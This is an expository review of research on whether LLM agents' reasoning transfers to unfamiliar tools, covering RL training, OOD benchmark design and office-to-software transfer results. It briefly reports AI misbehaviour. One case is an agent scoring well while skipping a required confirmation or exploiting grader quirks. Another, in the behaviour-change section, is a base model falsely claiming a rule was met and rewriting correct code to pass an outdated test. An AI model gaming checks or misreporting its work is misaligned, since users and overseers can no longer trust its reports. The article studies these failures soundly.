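# Does Reasoning Learned in One Domain Transfer to Unfamiliar Tools? Evidence from Large Language Models

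## What it means for reasoning to transfer to unfamiliar tools

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a large body of text, then usually train it further on problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics, to improve its reasoning before it answers. This later training covers only a few kinds of problem, but users connect the model to booking systems, spreadsheets and company databases that the training never included. Transfer means that training on one kind of task improves the model's performance on another. Most of the controlled experiments on transfer date from 2025 and 2026, and researchers interpret them differently.

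### One loop, two sets of tools

An agent is a language model that repeatedly reasons in text, calls a tool and reads the result. The software around the model, known as the harness, supplies the prompt and the tools and runs this loop. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent for mathematics, starting from the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Its only tool is a code interpreter. The model writes some reasoning, then code enclosed between two markers. When the model writes the closing marker, the harness pauses it, runs the code in a sandbox and inserts the output or error message into the text. The model then continues until it writes more code or gives its final answer.

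Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, give a typical problem: find the greatest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whichever of its digits one changes to 1. The model writes a short program that tests every candidate from 9999 downwards, and the interpreter returns 5694. The full record of one such attempt is a trajectory. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, write it as

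τ = {u, (a₀, o₀), (a₁, o₁), …, (a_T, o_T)}

where u is the instruction, each action a contains both the reasoning and the tool call, and each observation o is what comes back.

Suppose someone connects this mathematical model to the small simulated airline in the test *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). The airline has 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations, 13 tools and a written policy, and a second language model plays the customer. The tools are all new to the mathematical model, which receives a schema for each one giving its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. One version of the schema for `update_reservation_flights`, the function that changes a booking, appears in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026). Its arguments are a reservation number such as ZFA04Y, a cabin (`basic_economy`, `economy` or `business`) and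 a list of flights, each with a flight number and a date in the form YYYY-MM-DD.

*D-CORE* (2026) includes a customer's request to the same airline. The customer gives a user ID, does not have the reservation number, and wants the cheapest economy seat on the day after the original flight. To handle this well, an agent might take these steps.

1. It reasons that the user ID is enough to start with and calls `get_user_details`. The result lists two reservations and does not settle which one the customer means.
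2. It calls `get_reservation_details` on each, and so learns the routes, dates and cabins. If both could fit, it asks the customer.
3. It compares the booking with the policy, which states that "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". If the ticket is basic economy, the agent must refuse the change.
4. Otherwise it searches for flights on the following day and compares prices.
5. It lists the details of the change, asks how the customer wants to pay or receive the refund, and waits for an explicit yes.
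6. It calls `update_reservation_flights`, reads the result and tells the customer.

The third step is easy to get wrong because the booking function does not enforce the rule, so a forbidden change goes through without an error. Yao and colleagues score the attempt by comparing the final database with the one correct outcome and checking the agent's replies for any required information. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. They point out that a reward of 1 does not guarantee that the agent acted properly, because it could have skipped the confirmation and still produced the correct database.

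### What could carry over, and what could not

Several skills that help in mathematics have counterparts in the airline tasks. An agent that lacks a reservation number can find it from the user ID, just as a solver finds an unknown quantity from known ones. Breaking a task into steps, repairing a call after an error message and checking a result before finishing help in both domains.

Learning algebra doesn't teach a model the booking rules, such as that a basic economy ticket cannot be changed or that this airline writes dates with the year first. Nor does it teach smaller conventions. In an exchange from *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025), the customer changes only the return journey, yet the agent's call lists all four flights, including the two that stay the same. The model has to get such details from the prompt. When Yao and colleagues removed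 the policy from the prompt, the success rate of GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks.

A habit that carries over can also do damage. Trying something and correcting it afterwards is sensible in a code sandbox, where a wrong program wastes a little time. At the airline, the same habit can wrongly change somebody's booking, because some function calls write to the database.

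The airline is a demanding case because both the subject and the tools are new. Chen and colleagues changed only the subject. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a code interpreter, then tested it on physics, biology and other fields with the same interpreter. A positive result in that test suggests that the model can use a familiar tool on new material, but leaves open whether it could use thirteen functions it has never called.

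### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example solutions by adjusting its parameters to make each token in an example more probable where it appears. Feng and colleagues made their examples from written solutions to math problems. They replaced calculations done by hand with code and its output, and threw away every example that ended in a wrong answer.

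Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts. Each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics, a simple program can supply the reward. The grader described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) extracts the final answer from a marked box and compares it with the known answer. Feng and colleagues gave +1 for a match and −1 for anything else, with no credit for code that merely runs. At the airline, the comparison of databases can supply the reward. Researchers call training with such checks RL with verifiable rewards. In this simple form, the reward depends only on the outcome, and the reasoning is not graded separately.

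Many projects use SFT first and RL second. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) wanted to train Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on long office tasks. Before this training, the model rarely solved a task even in four attempts, so RL would have had almost no successes to reinforce. They therefore had the model imitate 3,000 high-scoring trajectories from another model, Kimi K2.6, before RL.

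Most of the studies use a form of RL that compares attempts at the same task with one another. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the best-known version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts one task several times, and each attempt i receives an advantage:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here R_i is the reward of that attempt, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the group. Xi and colleagues use groups of eight. Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed, with reward 1, and six fail, with reward 0. The mean is 0.25, and the squared deviations add up to 1.5. Using the definition of standard deviation in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), we divide 1.5 by eight and take the square root, which gives 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two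 successful attempts and lowers it for those in the six failures, within limits that stop any single update from changing the model too much.

If a share p of the group succeeds, the advantage is √((1 − p)/p) for a success and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure. A lone success among eight therefore gets +2.65, while one among two gets +1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing by a small standard deviation inflates the advantages on tasks that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

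When all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, the learning signal fades. This happens on tasks that are far too hard or far too easy. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) drops such groups from training. Mehta and colleagues instead gave partial credit for the share of a task's conditions that the agent met, plus a small minimum reward for effort. In a trial with four attempts per task, 16.8% of tasks had a full success, but 82.7% produced some reward under this scheme.

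The formula gives every action in a trajectory the same advantage, so the update does not separate general skills that may transfer from tricks that work only in one environment. If an agent checks the policy, confirms with the customer and books the right flight, the update reinforces the checking, but it equally reinforces any reliance on quirks of that environment that helped the attempt to score. Mehta and colleagues list possible quirks, including regularities in the tool schemas, in how the grader parses answers and in the templates behind the tasks.

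### Strategies, gains and losses

A reasoning strategy is a general way of attacking a problem, such as working backwards, enumerating cases or checking a result before finishing. Pang and Wang, for example, show a model the code of a function f that turns one string of digits into another, together with an output y, and ask for inputs x such that f(x) = y. The model can derive x by reversing f step by step, or it can guess whole strings and test them. Either strategy can earn the reward on a short string, but guessing is hopeless on a long one. *Select and Improve* (2026) uses a different pair of strategies, reasoning forwards and reasoning backwards. Deciding whether two solutions use the same strategy takes some judgement. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes strategies by how a solution represents the problem and by its key mechanism, so two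 solutions that differ only in notation or arithmetic count as one strategy.

An environment is the set of tools, data, rules and scoring within which an agent acts. Test tasks are in-distribution if they come from the same kind of tasks, tools and scoring as the training data, even when each individual task is new. They are out-of-distribution (OOD) if they differ in some stated way, such as difficulty, tools, domain or harness. Researchers apply the OOD label to both small and large differences. Most of Pang and Wang's OOD tests keep the puzzle's format but use longer strings or require more solutions. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts a test as OOD only if its whole environment was absent from training.

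Xi and colleagues measure how much a model's score improves over the base model in the environment used for training (the held-in gain) and in environments not used for training (the held-out gain). As an invented example, suppose training on mathematics raises a model's score on a set of mathematical problems from 40% to 65% and its success rate on airline tasks from 30% to 36%. The held-in gain is 25 points and the held-out gain is 6 points.

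Transfer is a held-out gain. If the airline score had dropped from 30% to 22%, that would be forgetting, a held-out loss. If it had stayed at 30%, the model would only have kept an ability it already had. Base models can often read a schema and call an unfamiliar function before the training under study begins, so a good score on new tools is evidence of transfer only if it is higher than the base model's. Liu and colleagues saw scores in unseen environments fall during RL in their preliminary experiments, and they looked for ways to prevent this. Part of the better generalization they report may therefore be a smaller loss rather than a gain over the base model.

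Defining transfer by scores makes it measurable, but scores don't show why performance changed. The airline score might rise because the model plans better, or because it no longer quits tasks halfway. The score might also stay the same despite better planning if every tool call fails because of a badly formatted date.

### One attempt or many

Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves in one attempt, and Pass@N the share that it solves in at least one of N attempts. For a single task on which each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

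Pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p = 0.05, a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time, but the chance of at least one success is 56% in 16 attempts and 96% in 64. If p = 0, more attempts don't help. Researchers therefore use Pass@N at large N to test what a model can do at all, and Pass@1 to test what it usually does.

Pass@1 and Pass@64 rise and fall together on a single task, but Cheng and colleagues point out that they may not do so over a set of tasks. For example, a base model that solves each of two tasks with probability 0.3 has a Pass@1 of 30% and a Pass@64 of nearly 100%, because it almost certainly solves both within 64 attempts. If training raises the first probability to 0.9 and lowers the second to zero, Pass@1 rises to 45% while Pass@64 falls to 50%. Reporting only Pass@1 would show the improvement but hide the loss of the second task.

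An airline would care about a third quantity, pass^k, which Yao and colleagues define as the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. For a single task with success rate p, this is p^k. An agent that handles a request correctly nine times in ten has only a 43% chance of handling it correctly eight times in a row.

Researchers interpret the evidence in four competing ways. Mehta and colleagues argue that training on long tasks with many tools changes a model's working habits, such as how often it verifies a result, and that these changes help in fields the training left out. The experiments of Xi and colleagues support the view that gains stay local, with large improvements in the training environment and small or uneven ones elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues argue that training reweights existing strategies, so performance on a new task improves or declines depending on whether the strategy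 it needs has become more or less common. Liu and colleagues argue that transfer depends on the make-up of the training environments, especially how much information an agent must sift and how far ahead it must plan.

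## How tests of unfamiliar tool use are built

The OOD label covers both small and large changes, so transfer results are hard to compare without knowing what was new in each test and how the researchers kept it out of training.

### What can be new

If an agent's only extra training was in the simulated airline of *τ-bench*, a test can change any of the following, listed roughly from mild to severe.

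| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Task instances | Another customer wants to change another booking. |
| Difficulty or length | One customer wants to change five bookings and sets a limit on the total cost. |
| Tool schemas | The function that changes a booking has a new name and takes dates with the day first, but does the same thing. |
| The tools themselves | The airline adds functions for hotel rooms, which the agent has never called. |
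| Domain | The agent moves to a hospital's patient records, with new tools and new rules. |
| Harness | The agent must write raw web requests, where it used to fill in the arguments of a function. |

The order is only approximate, since a model may cope with a new subject and still stumble over a new way of writing calls.

Some tests isolate one of these changes. Xi and colleagues varied only difficulty. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eight times on each task in an environment, sorted the tasks into easy and hard by the model's average score, then trained on one group and tested on the other. "Hard" here means hard for that model. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) changes only the schema. A server between the harness and the model gives the model a rewritten schema, translates each call back into its original form and runs the original tool. The tasks, data and scoring stay the same,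 so a consistent difference in score must come from the schema.

Most tests change several things at once. In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on tasks built from 373 tools, some for general use and others for finance, biology, medicine and academic work. They then compared each outside benchmark with this training on five points: the tasks, the pool of tools, the set of tools offered for a single task, the format of the calls, and whether actions change a lasting state. The pool and the set are separate points because an agent may know two tools well but never have been offered both in the same task.

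GAIA, a benchmark of general research questions, has new tasks and a new set of familiar tools. SWE-bench Verified, where the agent repairs real software, adds unfamiliar tools and a lasting state. MedAgentBench, which uses medical records, also requires the agent to write raw web requests, so it changes all five factors, and any of them could cause a poor score.

### Training in one environment and testing in the others

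Xi and colleagues use five text environments: a web shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items in Minecraft (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld) and a simple grid world (BabyAI).

1. Measure the base model in all five environments.
2. Train a separate copy of it in each environment.
3. Test every copy in all five.

This produces a grid of 25 scores, five for the held-in gain and twenty for the held-out gain. The researchers know exactly what the added training contained, and every copy starts from the same base model and is scored the same way.

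The weakness is the choice of environments. WebShop and SearchQA both reward good search queries, so they are more similar to each other than either is to a grid world, and an average over twenty pairs depends on how many pairs are this similar. The environments also give agents different amounts of help. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, while ALFWorld answers every invalid action with "Nothing happens." An agent that moves from BabyAI to ALFWorld therefore faces an unfamiliar subject and no longer has a list of valid actions.

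### Holding out tools

A second type of test keeps the environment's general design and withholds some of its tools. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) at Apple used this approach with invented phone and web apps in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, first writes the format of an app's database, then the Python functions that read or change the database. Next it writes tasks, each with a starting database, a program that checks the outcome and a sample solution. A task is kept only if the checker rejects the starting database and accepts the one the sample solution produces.

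The training set covers 64 apps with 10,472 functions, and the holdout has four other apps with 25 tasks each. After SFT on 32,768 tasks, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 1.5% to 63.0% on the held-out apps and from 39.3% to 49.9% on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a benchmark built by another group. The starting scores differ too much to compare the two gains directly. Still, part of the 61.5-point gain probably comes from the model learning the coding style and interface of the training apps, which the held-out apps share because they have the same author. For the same reason, Mehta and colleagues treat the holdout from their own environment only as a check that the training worked.

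Researchers can apply the same idea to single functions, such as string operations, or to tools added after training ends.

### Using outside benchmarks

To avoid shared habits of design, researchers turn to benchmarks that other people built. Five of them recur throughout the literature on tool use.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) began with short requests. According to *GenesisFunc* (2026), the model may receive one function schema, or two to four of which only one fits, and some requests need several calls at once. The grader either parses the call and compares its structure with the correct one, or runs the call. Version 3 added multi-turn conversations. Szot and colleagues count 800 of these multi-turn tasks, with 129 functions in eight domains. In some, a necessary function or argument is missing at first, or a tool returns a very long output.

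*τ-bench*, also called TauBench, has a retail shop as well as the airline. Its successor, Tau2Bench, adds a telecom company to the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks. In Tau2Bench, the simulated customer can also act on the shared environment, so the agent has to coordinate with the customer. By October 2026 there was also a τ³-bench, which *Prefix Executability* (2026) uses.

ACEBench has Chinese and English versions, with separate scores for normal calls, special cases and multi-step agent tasks. Toolathlon is the broadest of the five. Chen, Zhang and colleagues count 604 tools from 32 apps, and each task comes with its own selection.

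Careful developers choose such benchmarks before training and keep the tasks and graders out of the training data. They use other evidence to choose the reward, the training settings and the stopping point. After training, they run the base model and the trained model under the same protocol and report every result, including those where the trained model does worse. The team at Surge AI followed most of this procedure.

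### Waiting for new tasks, or generating them

If a benchmark appears after the developers have collected their training data, its tasks cannot be in that data. This protection needs no cooperation from the developers, but it is temporary because the next generation of models may train on the published tasks. Some benchmarks, such as LiveBench, therefore replace their questions regularly. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) points out that answers may still leak during the test if an agent can find them on the web.

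New tasks can also be harder, which makes it difficult to tell why scores fall. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) extends Tau2Bench with automatically generated tasks, and models that nearly saturated the original scored lower on the extension. The generator was designed to produce difficult tasks, so scores could have fallen even for a model that had never seen Tau2Bench, and the drop doesn't prove that the models had memorized the original tasks.

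Maekawa and colleagues go further and generate the tools themselves when the test is run. Each function has a random name such as `func_yep`, takes certain variables and returns another. The agent is given the values of a few variables and must find a target value by calling functions in the right order. It receives the function schemas but not the graph that connects the functions. If it passes a wrong value, the function returns a wrong number without an error message.

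This design rules out memorized tasks and lets the researchers set the task length and the number of irrelevant functions. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, solved 72.5% of tasks that needed five functions, 38.2% of those that needed ten and 15.0% of those that needed twenty. Many errors came from passing on old or incorrect values. When the researchers restated the known values at each step, GPT-5's success rate in that comparison rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. The tasks' novelty also makes them less realistic, since only type labels link the functions and knowledge of airlines or spreadsheets cannot help.

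### MAVEN-Bench in detail

Templates are a compromise between fixed tasks and random ones. The author writes a problem once and leaves some numbers open, so that it can produce many versions. MAVEN-Bench, a test of mathematics and physics with tools, consists of 100 such templates. *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (October 2025) introduced it under the name MAVEN. In a revised account, *MAVEN* (May 2026), Ghugarkar, Bhat and colleagues call the benchmark MAVEN-Bench and use MAVEN as the name of a scaffold, meaning extra software that structures a model's work.

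Specialists wrote the original problems in calculus, algebra, linear algebra, mechanics, thermodynamics, electromagnetism and applied mathematics, and specified a safe sequence of tool calls for each. They then made the problems harder by adding irrelevant terms, rearranging formulas and choosing ill-conditioned parameters, where a small change in the input greatly changes the answer. They ran the reference solutions under altered solver settings to check that the answers were stable, and human reviewers examined the results.

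An expression from the paper's own example shows how parameters can matter. The agent asks a tool to differentiate At³ − Bt² + Ct and receives 3At² − 2Bt + C. Setting this to zero gives the turning points of the curve:

t = (B ± √(B² − 3AC)) / (3A)

Suppose A = 1 and B = 3. When C = 2.99, the curve has two turning points, at about t = 0.94 and t = 1.06. When C = 3, they merge at t = 1, which is neither a maximum nor a minimum. When C = 3.01, it has none. A solver with a loose tolerance might return roughly t = 1 in all three cases, so a careful agent also checks the expression under the root or the second derivative.

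During the test, the agent must do every calculation with a tool, and each response may contain only one call. A server stores each result under a step number, and the agent can retrieve it later. When it finishes, the agent sends a fixed message. GPT-4.1 scores the full record of calls, outputs and the final answer. It awards up to 70 points for tool use, 20 for correctness and 10 for approach, which includes checking results and handling units. Accuracy is a separate figure, the share of problems solved from start to finish.

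The scaffold comes from CoreThink AI, where the paper's first two authors work. It extracts the relevant facts from the conversation, has the model write one small subtask, builds the tool call, runs it and checks the result. If the check fails, it revises the subtask or the call. The model's parameters do not change. All the models in these results date from 2025.

| Model | Accuracy alone (%) | Rubric score alone (of 100) | Accuracy with the scaffold (%) |
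|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70 | 94.2 | – |
| Kimi K2 | 57 | 92.4 | – |
| Grok 4 | 55 | 88.2 | 69 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 48 | 88.9 | 71 |
| GLM-4.5 | 43 | 88.0 | 59 |
| o4-mini | 38 | 76.7 | – |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 61.1 | 66 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 | – | 54 |

A rubric score in the nineties is a poor measure of how often the agent gets the right answer. With the scaffold, GPT-OSS-120b has a rubric score of 95.1 but an accuracy of only 71%. Most of the gap comes from the rubric's weights. An agent that chooses sensible tools and makes one mistake near the end keeps nearly all of its 70 points for tool use, although its answer is wrong. Even if every success earned the full 100 points, the failures must have averaged at least (95.1 − 71) / 0.29, or about 83 points. Failures also earn points for correctness, because that score covers intermediate results. It averages 18.2 out of 20, so the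 failures must have averaged at least 13.8.

### Is MAVEN-Bench out-of-distribution?

*On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* describes its test as "a new out of distribution (OOD) benchmark". In the later version, Ghugarkar and colleagues call it a stress test, which is easier to defend because nobody outside the laboratories knows what data these models were trained on or can check the OOD label. Calculus and mechanics are standard textbook subjects, and tools with names like `integrate` and `solve_equation` would be familiar to a model trained on ordinary mathematical code. The unusual parts are the protocol and the awkward parameters.

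The October paper's argument for a failure of generalization is that several models do well on older benchmarks such as TauBench but much worse on this one, perhaps because they had overfitted to the older tests. Harder problems and a strict protocol would produce the same pattern. The scaffold results at least partly support this second explanation. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 32% to 66% without any training, so many of its failures cannot have come from a lack of mathematical ability. Ghugarkar and colleagues accept that allowing only one call per response may disadvantage models built to work more freely. GPT-OSS-120b's rise from 48% to 71% is likewise evidence about harnesses rather than transfer from training.

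The templates allowed a better test of generalization than the published results provide. Each model attempted only one version of each template, 100 tasks in all, so the scores do not show whether a model that solves one version also solves the others. The small sample also makes close comparisons unreliable. At 70% accuracy the standard error is about 4.6 points, and the scaffolded model leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by a single task.

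The reporting also has problems. In the October version, if a model broke the rules, the evaluators tried to reconstruct its intended tool calls and scored them under the same rubric. In the May version, reconstructed attempts no longer count as successes. Yet the accuracies and rubric scores for all eight models on the main leaderboard are identical in both versions. Either the new rule affected none of these results or the authors kept the old numbers.

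A second table compares the scaffold with other models on the established benchmarks. Six of its eight columns have the same airline and retail scores for TauBench and Tau2Bench. OpenAI's o3 has 52.0% on both airline tests and 70.4% on both retail tests. Most of the table's outside scores come from *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (Fang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which reports 64.8% and 80.2% for o3 on Tau2Bench. Its Tau2Bench scores for the other five models also differ from the table's, so someone seems to have copied the TauBench values into the Tau2Bench rows. As a result, the table shows the scaffold tied with GPT-5 for the top Tau2Bench airline score, at 62.0%, when o3 actually scored higher. The scaffold still has the best overall average after correction, but its makers ran it themselves and took most of the competing scores from other sources.

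### Questions for any OOD claim

The most basic difference among these tests is what changes between training and test. Szot and colleagues call their four held-out apps "within-distribution", although every function in them is new to the model. Fang and colleagues call the Chinese version of ACEBench out-of-distribution for models they also tested on the English version. Both labels are reasonable given the training each team had in mind, but a reader who compared only the labels would misjudge how severe the two tests are.

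The contents of commercial models' training data are usually not public. For open-weight models, researchers can describe the training they added, but not the pretraining. Mehta and colleagues say that they cannot audit the pretraining data of their base model, Qwen3.5, so they do not claim that their benchmarks were new to it. Comparing the further-trained model with its base model helps, because both share the same pretraining, but further training might still make a model better at using solutions it had already memorized.

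Who saw the test scores, and when, also matters, because a developer can fit a model to a benchmark without training on any of its tasks, by keeping the version that scores best. For example, if twenty versions of a model all have a true success rate of 50% on a benchmark of 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the twenty will score about 59% on average, even though all the versions are equally good.

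Szot and colleagues trained 849 models to find the best mixture of training data, judging by scores on their own held-out apps and on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone tasks. They kept two other benchmarks, BFCL and ASTRA-Bench, out of that analysis. With the chosen mixture, Qwen3.5-9B gained 29.8 points on AppWorld, 10.6 on BFCL and 3.7 on ASTRA-Bench. The BFCL and ASTRA-Bench gains are cleaner evidence of transfer because those scores were not used to choose the mixture. That choice may not explain why AppWorld improved most, since the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and starting score.

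Finally, tool schemas may overlap between training and test, which gives a model an advantage with functions it has practised using, even if every task is new. Some researchers avoid this overlap by design. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses training tools that differ from those of BFCL and ACEBench in both schema and domain. Others accept some overlap and disclose it, as Mehta and colleagues do for tool schemas they reused from Toolathlon.

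In *ToolLoop*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much overlap between training and test functions affected a model's score. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 11,000 synthetic examples whose functions came partly from BFCL, and its score on BFCL's single-turn tasks rose from 82.14% to 86.40%. When they removed the overlapping functions, generated a slightly smaller training set and trained again, the score was 86.07%. Overlapping functions therefore accounted for less than a tenth of the gain in this experiment. However, the new training examples still came in the same four categories as the test, from a single function to several parallel calls, so the second model was tested on unfamiliar functions but not on unfamiliar types of task.

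## The view that training teaches working habits that carry over

On this view, long tasks teach a model how to organize its work, and the skill stays useful when the subject and the tools change. Mehta and colleagues argued for this in August 2026, using a model trained on office work. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning in more detail for the same model.

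They suggest that pretraining has already taught a large model much of what it needs to know about spreadsheets and programming. When the model fails a long task, it has often dropped a requirement halfway through or declared the job finished without checking it. Such lapses can ruin an office task or a software repair, so training that makes them rarer in office work should also help with software, even if the model learns nothing new about code. Surge AI, the company behind both papers, notes that the model got better at coding even though none of the training tasks involved it.

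### From office work to software

The 363 training tasks cover documents, spreadsheets, calendars, web research and similar work. As an example, Ritchie and colleagues describe a request to review a company's software subscriptions and recommend which to renew, renegotiate or cancel. The agent has to find the contracts, collect usage figures from several services and make monthly and annual prices comparable. Even a sensible step, such as converting everything to a monthly price, can spoil the result if it hides that one annual contract renews automatically next week. Successful attempts at the training tasks usually took 30 to 40 turns of tool calls.

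The team first trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to imitate another model, Kimi K2.6, on these tasks, then trained it on them with RL. They compared the result with the base model on 40 office tasks kept out of training and on five outside benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks involve software. SWE-Bench Pro requires changes to real code repositories, and Terminal-Bench 2 consists of difficult command-line tasks.

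| Test | Base model (%) | Trained model (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office holdout | 10.0 | 27.5 | +17.5 |
| Toolathlon | 22.2 | 31.8 | +9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5 | 26.3 | +5.8 |
| Tau2Bench | 54.8 | 60.1 | +5.3 |
| BFCL, version 4 | 55.7 | 59.2 | +3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9 | 47.7 | +2.8 |

The held-in gain of 17.5 points is seven more tasks out of 40. Surge AI recommends comparing such a gain with the gains on outside benchmarks to judge how much of the improvement is specific to the training environment. Here the outside gains are 16% to 55% as large, but the comparison is rough because the tests start from very different scores.

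Toolathlon shows the largest held-out gain, but it is the test least independent of the training. The team reused some of its tool schemas and server software, and looked at its leaderboard when choosing the base model and the model to imitate. SWE-Bench Pro is better evidence because the added training contained neither its tasks nor its subject matter.

The August paper gives no significance tests. Mehta and colleagues lacked the task-by-task results they would have needed for proper confidence intervals on every benchmark. A rough calculation can treat the two scores on each benchmark as independent samples. For the 731 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the standard error of the difference is

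√(0.205 × 0.795 / 731 + 0.263 × 0.737 / 731) ≈ 2.2 points

so the gain of 5.8 points is about 2.6 standard errors, which would be unusual by chance. Toolathlon has only 108 tasks, and its larger gain is about 1.6 standard errors. On Terminal-Bench 2, with 89 tasks, the gain is two or three tasks and could easily be luck.

This calculation doesn't cover differences between training runs. The team made only one run, and another with a different random seed might have done better or worse. Performance fell in a second and a third pass through the same training tasks, which the team reads as a sign of overfitting.

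*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same company, gives some reassurance. It trained a different model, GLM 4.6, on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a fictional seller of computer parts. The model's held-in score rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. On Toolathlon, its average over three evaluation runs rose from 18.8% to 25.6%, and the number of tasks it solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19. Its retail score on Tau2Bench rose from 68.7% to 76.1%. Retail customer service is close to the training subject, but many Toolathlon tasks, such as managing server deployments or grading coursework, are not.

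Another objection to the office study is that Qwen may simply have copied the habits of a stronger model, since it imitated Kimi K2.6 before RL began. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the two stages. Kimi's demonstrations covered only office tasks, so better coding would still be transfer, but the habits might come more from imitation than from practice under a reward. GLM 4.6 learned by RL alone, and its gains show that held-out improvement doesn't require imitating a stronger model.

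### Four changes in behaviour

To find out what the trained model did differently, Ritchie and colleagues collected 103 tasks that it had passed and the base model had failed. Claude Opus 4.8 found where each failed attempt first went wrong, and the researchers checked its reports against the original trajectories before using them as examples. They sorted the differences into four groups.

- **Goal formation** means choosing the right immediate target. When a task asked how often clicks on a homepage led to store views, the base model divided clicks by views. It got rates above 100%, remarked that this was strange and carried on. The trained model divided views by clicks.
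- **State construction** means collecting the facts that the task depends on and keeping hold of them. The base model discarded spreadsheet cells that contained formulas because they didn't look like numbers. The trained model reopened the workbook in a way that showed the calculated values.
- **Goal stability** means keeping a requirement in force while fixing something else.
- **Verification** means checking the property that matters. The base model extracted 44 books from a library catalogue and then inspected its own file, which could not reveal that it had read only part of the catalogue. The trained model compared two views of the catalogue and found the same 347 history authors in both.

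Goal stability is the easiest habit to follow in a full example. One office task required a course plan in which every course was at second-year level, with a number in the 2000s. The base model wrote down this rule and correctly rejected STAT1010. Later, while fixing an overloaded semester, it chose STAT1010 as an elective and then stated that every course met the rule. The trained model chose ENG2010 and moved another course to reduce the load.

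The same lapse appeared in a SWE-Bench Pro coding task that required a parser to decode certain characters while preserving line breaks. The base model wrote correct code, then changed it to pass an old test that required the final line break to be removed. The trained model identified the test as out of date and kept its code.

These pairs are persuasive as illustrations, but the way the researchers selected them favours the trained model. If one attempt fails and the other succeeds, the successful one will nearly always look better organized somewhere. The opposite cases exist too. The 103 tasks include 77 from SWE-Bench Pro, while the net gain there was only about 42. If both figures come from the same runs, the trained model must have failed about 35 tasks that the base model had solved, and the researchers did not analyse those. (The figures may come from different runs. The 103 tasks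 also include 12 from the office holdout, where the trained model passed only 11 in the published scores.)

Measurements over all 731 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro avoid this selection. The trained model read files and search results about as often as before, but the share of repeated material fell from 22.5% to 14.3%. Its code changes added an average of 112 lines, compared with 416 for the base model. The share of runs that included a formal software test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The trained model was also more likely to keep editing after a test had passed, which suggests that it was using tests during the work as well as at the end. The added training contained no software engineering, so this is direct evidence that the model's way of working changed in a domain outside that training.

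More testing probably doesn't explain the whole gain in score. *CodeMidas* (2026), a study of RL on coding tasks, compared attempts at the same task by the same version of a model and found that the pass rate was 4.2 points higher when the agent had written and run its own checks. If checking caused that difference and formal tests helped Qwen as much, a 35.8-point increase in the share of runs with a test would add about 0.358 × 4.2 = 1.5 points to the score, roughly a quarter of the observed 5.8-point gain.

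Another concern is that the reward gave credit for activity as well as for meeting a task's conditions. An attempt that met fewer than half of the conditions still received a minimum reward of up to 0.40, made up of 0.05 for each of its first six tool calls, 0.05 for ending normally and 0.05 for using several different tools. An agent that met none of the conditions could therefore score as much as one that met a third of them. Mehta and colleagues accept that this minimum may account for some of the improvement in starting and finishing tasks, and they did not train a model without it. For example, the score in Toolathlon's office category rose from zero to 16.5% in an earlier evaluation, and part of that rise may come simply from finishing more of the work.

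The change in software testing is harder to explain this way. The base model already made about 26 read-only calls in an average run on SWE-Bench Pro, far more than the six that earned a reward, and the training did not reward running tests.

### How a reward might build a habit

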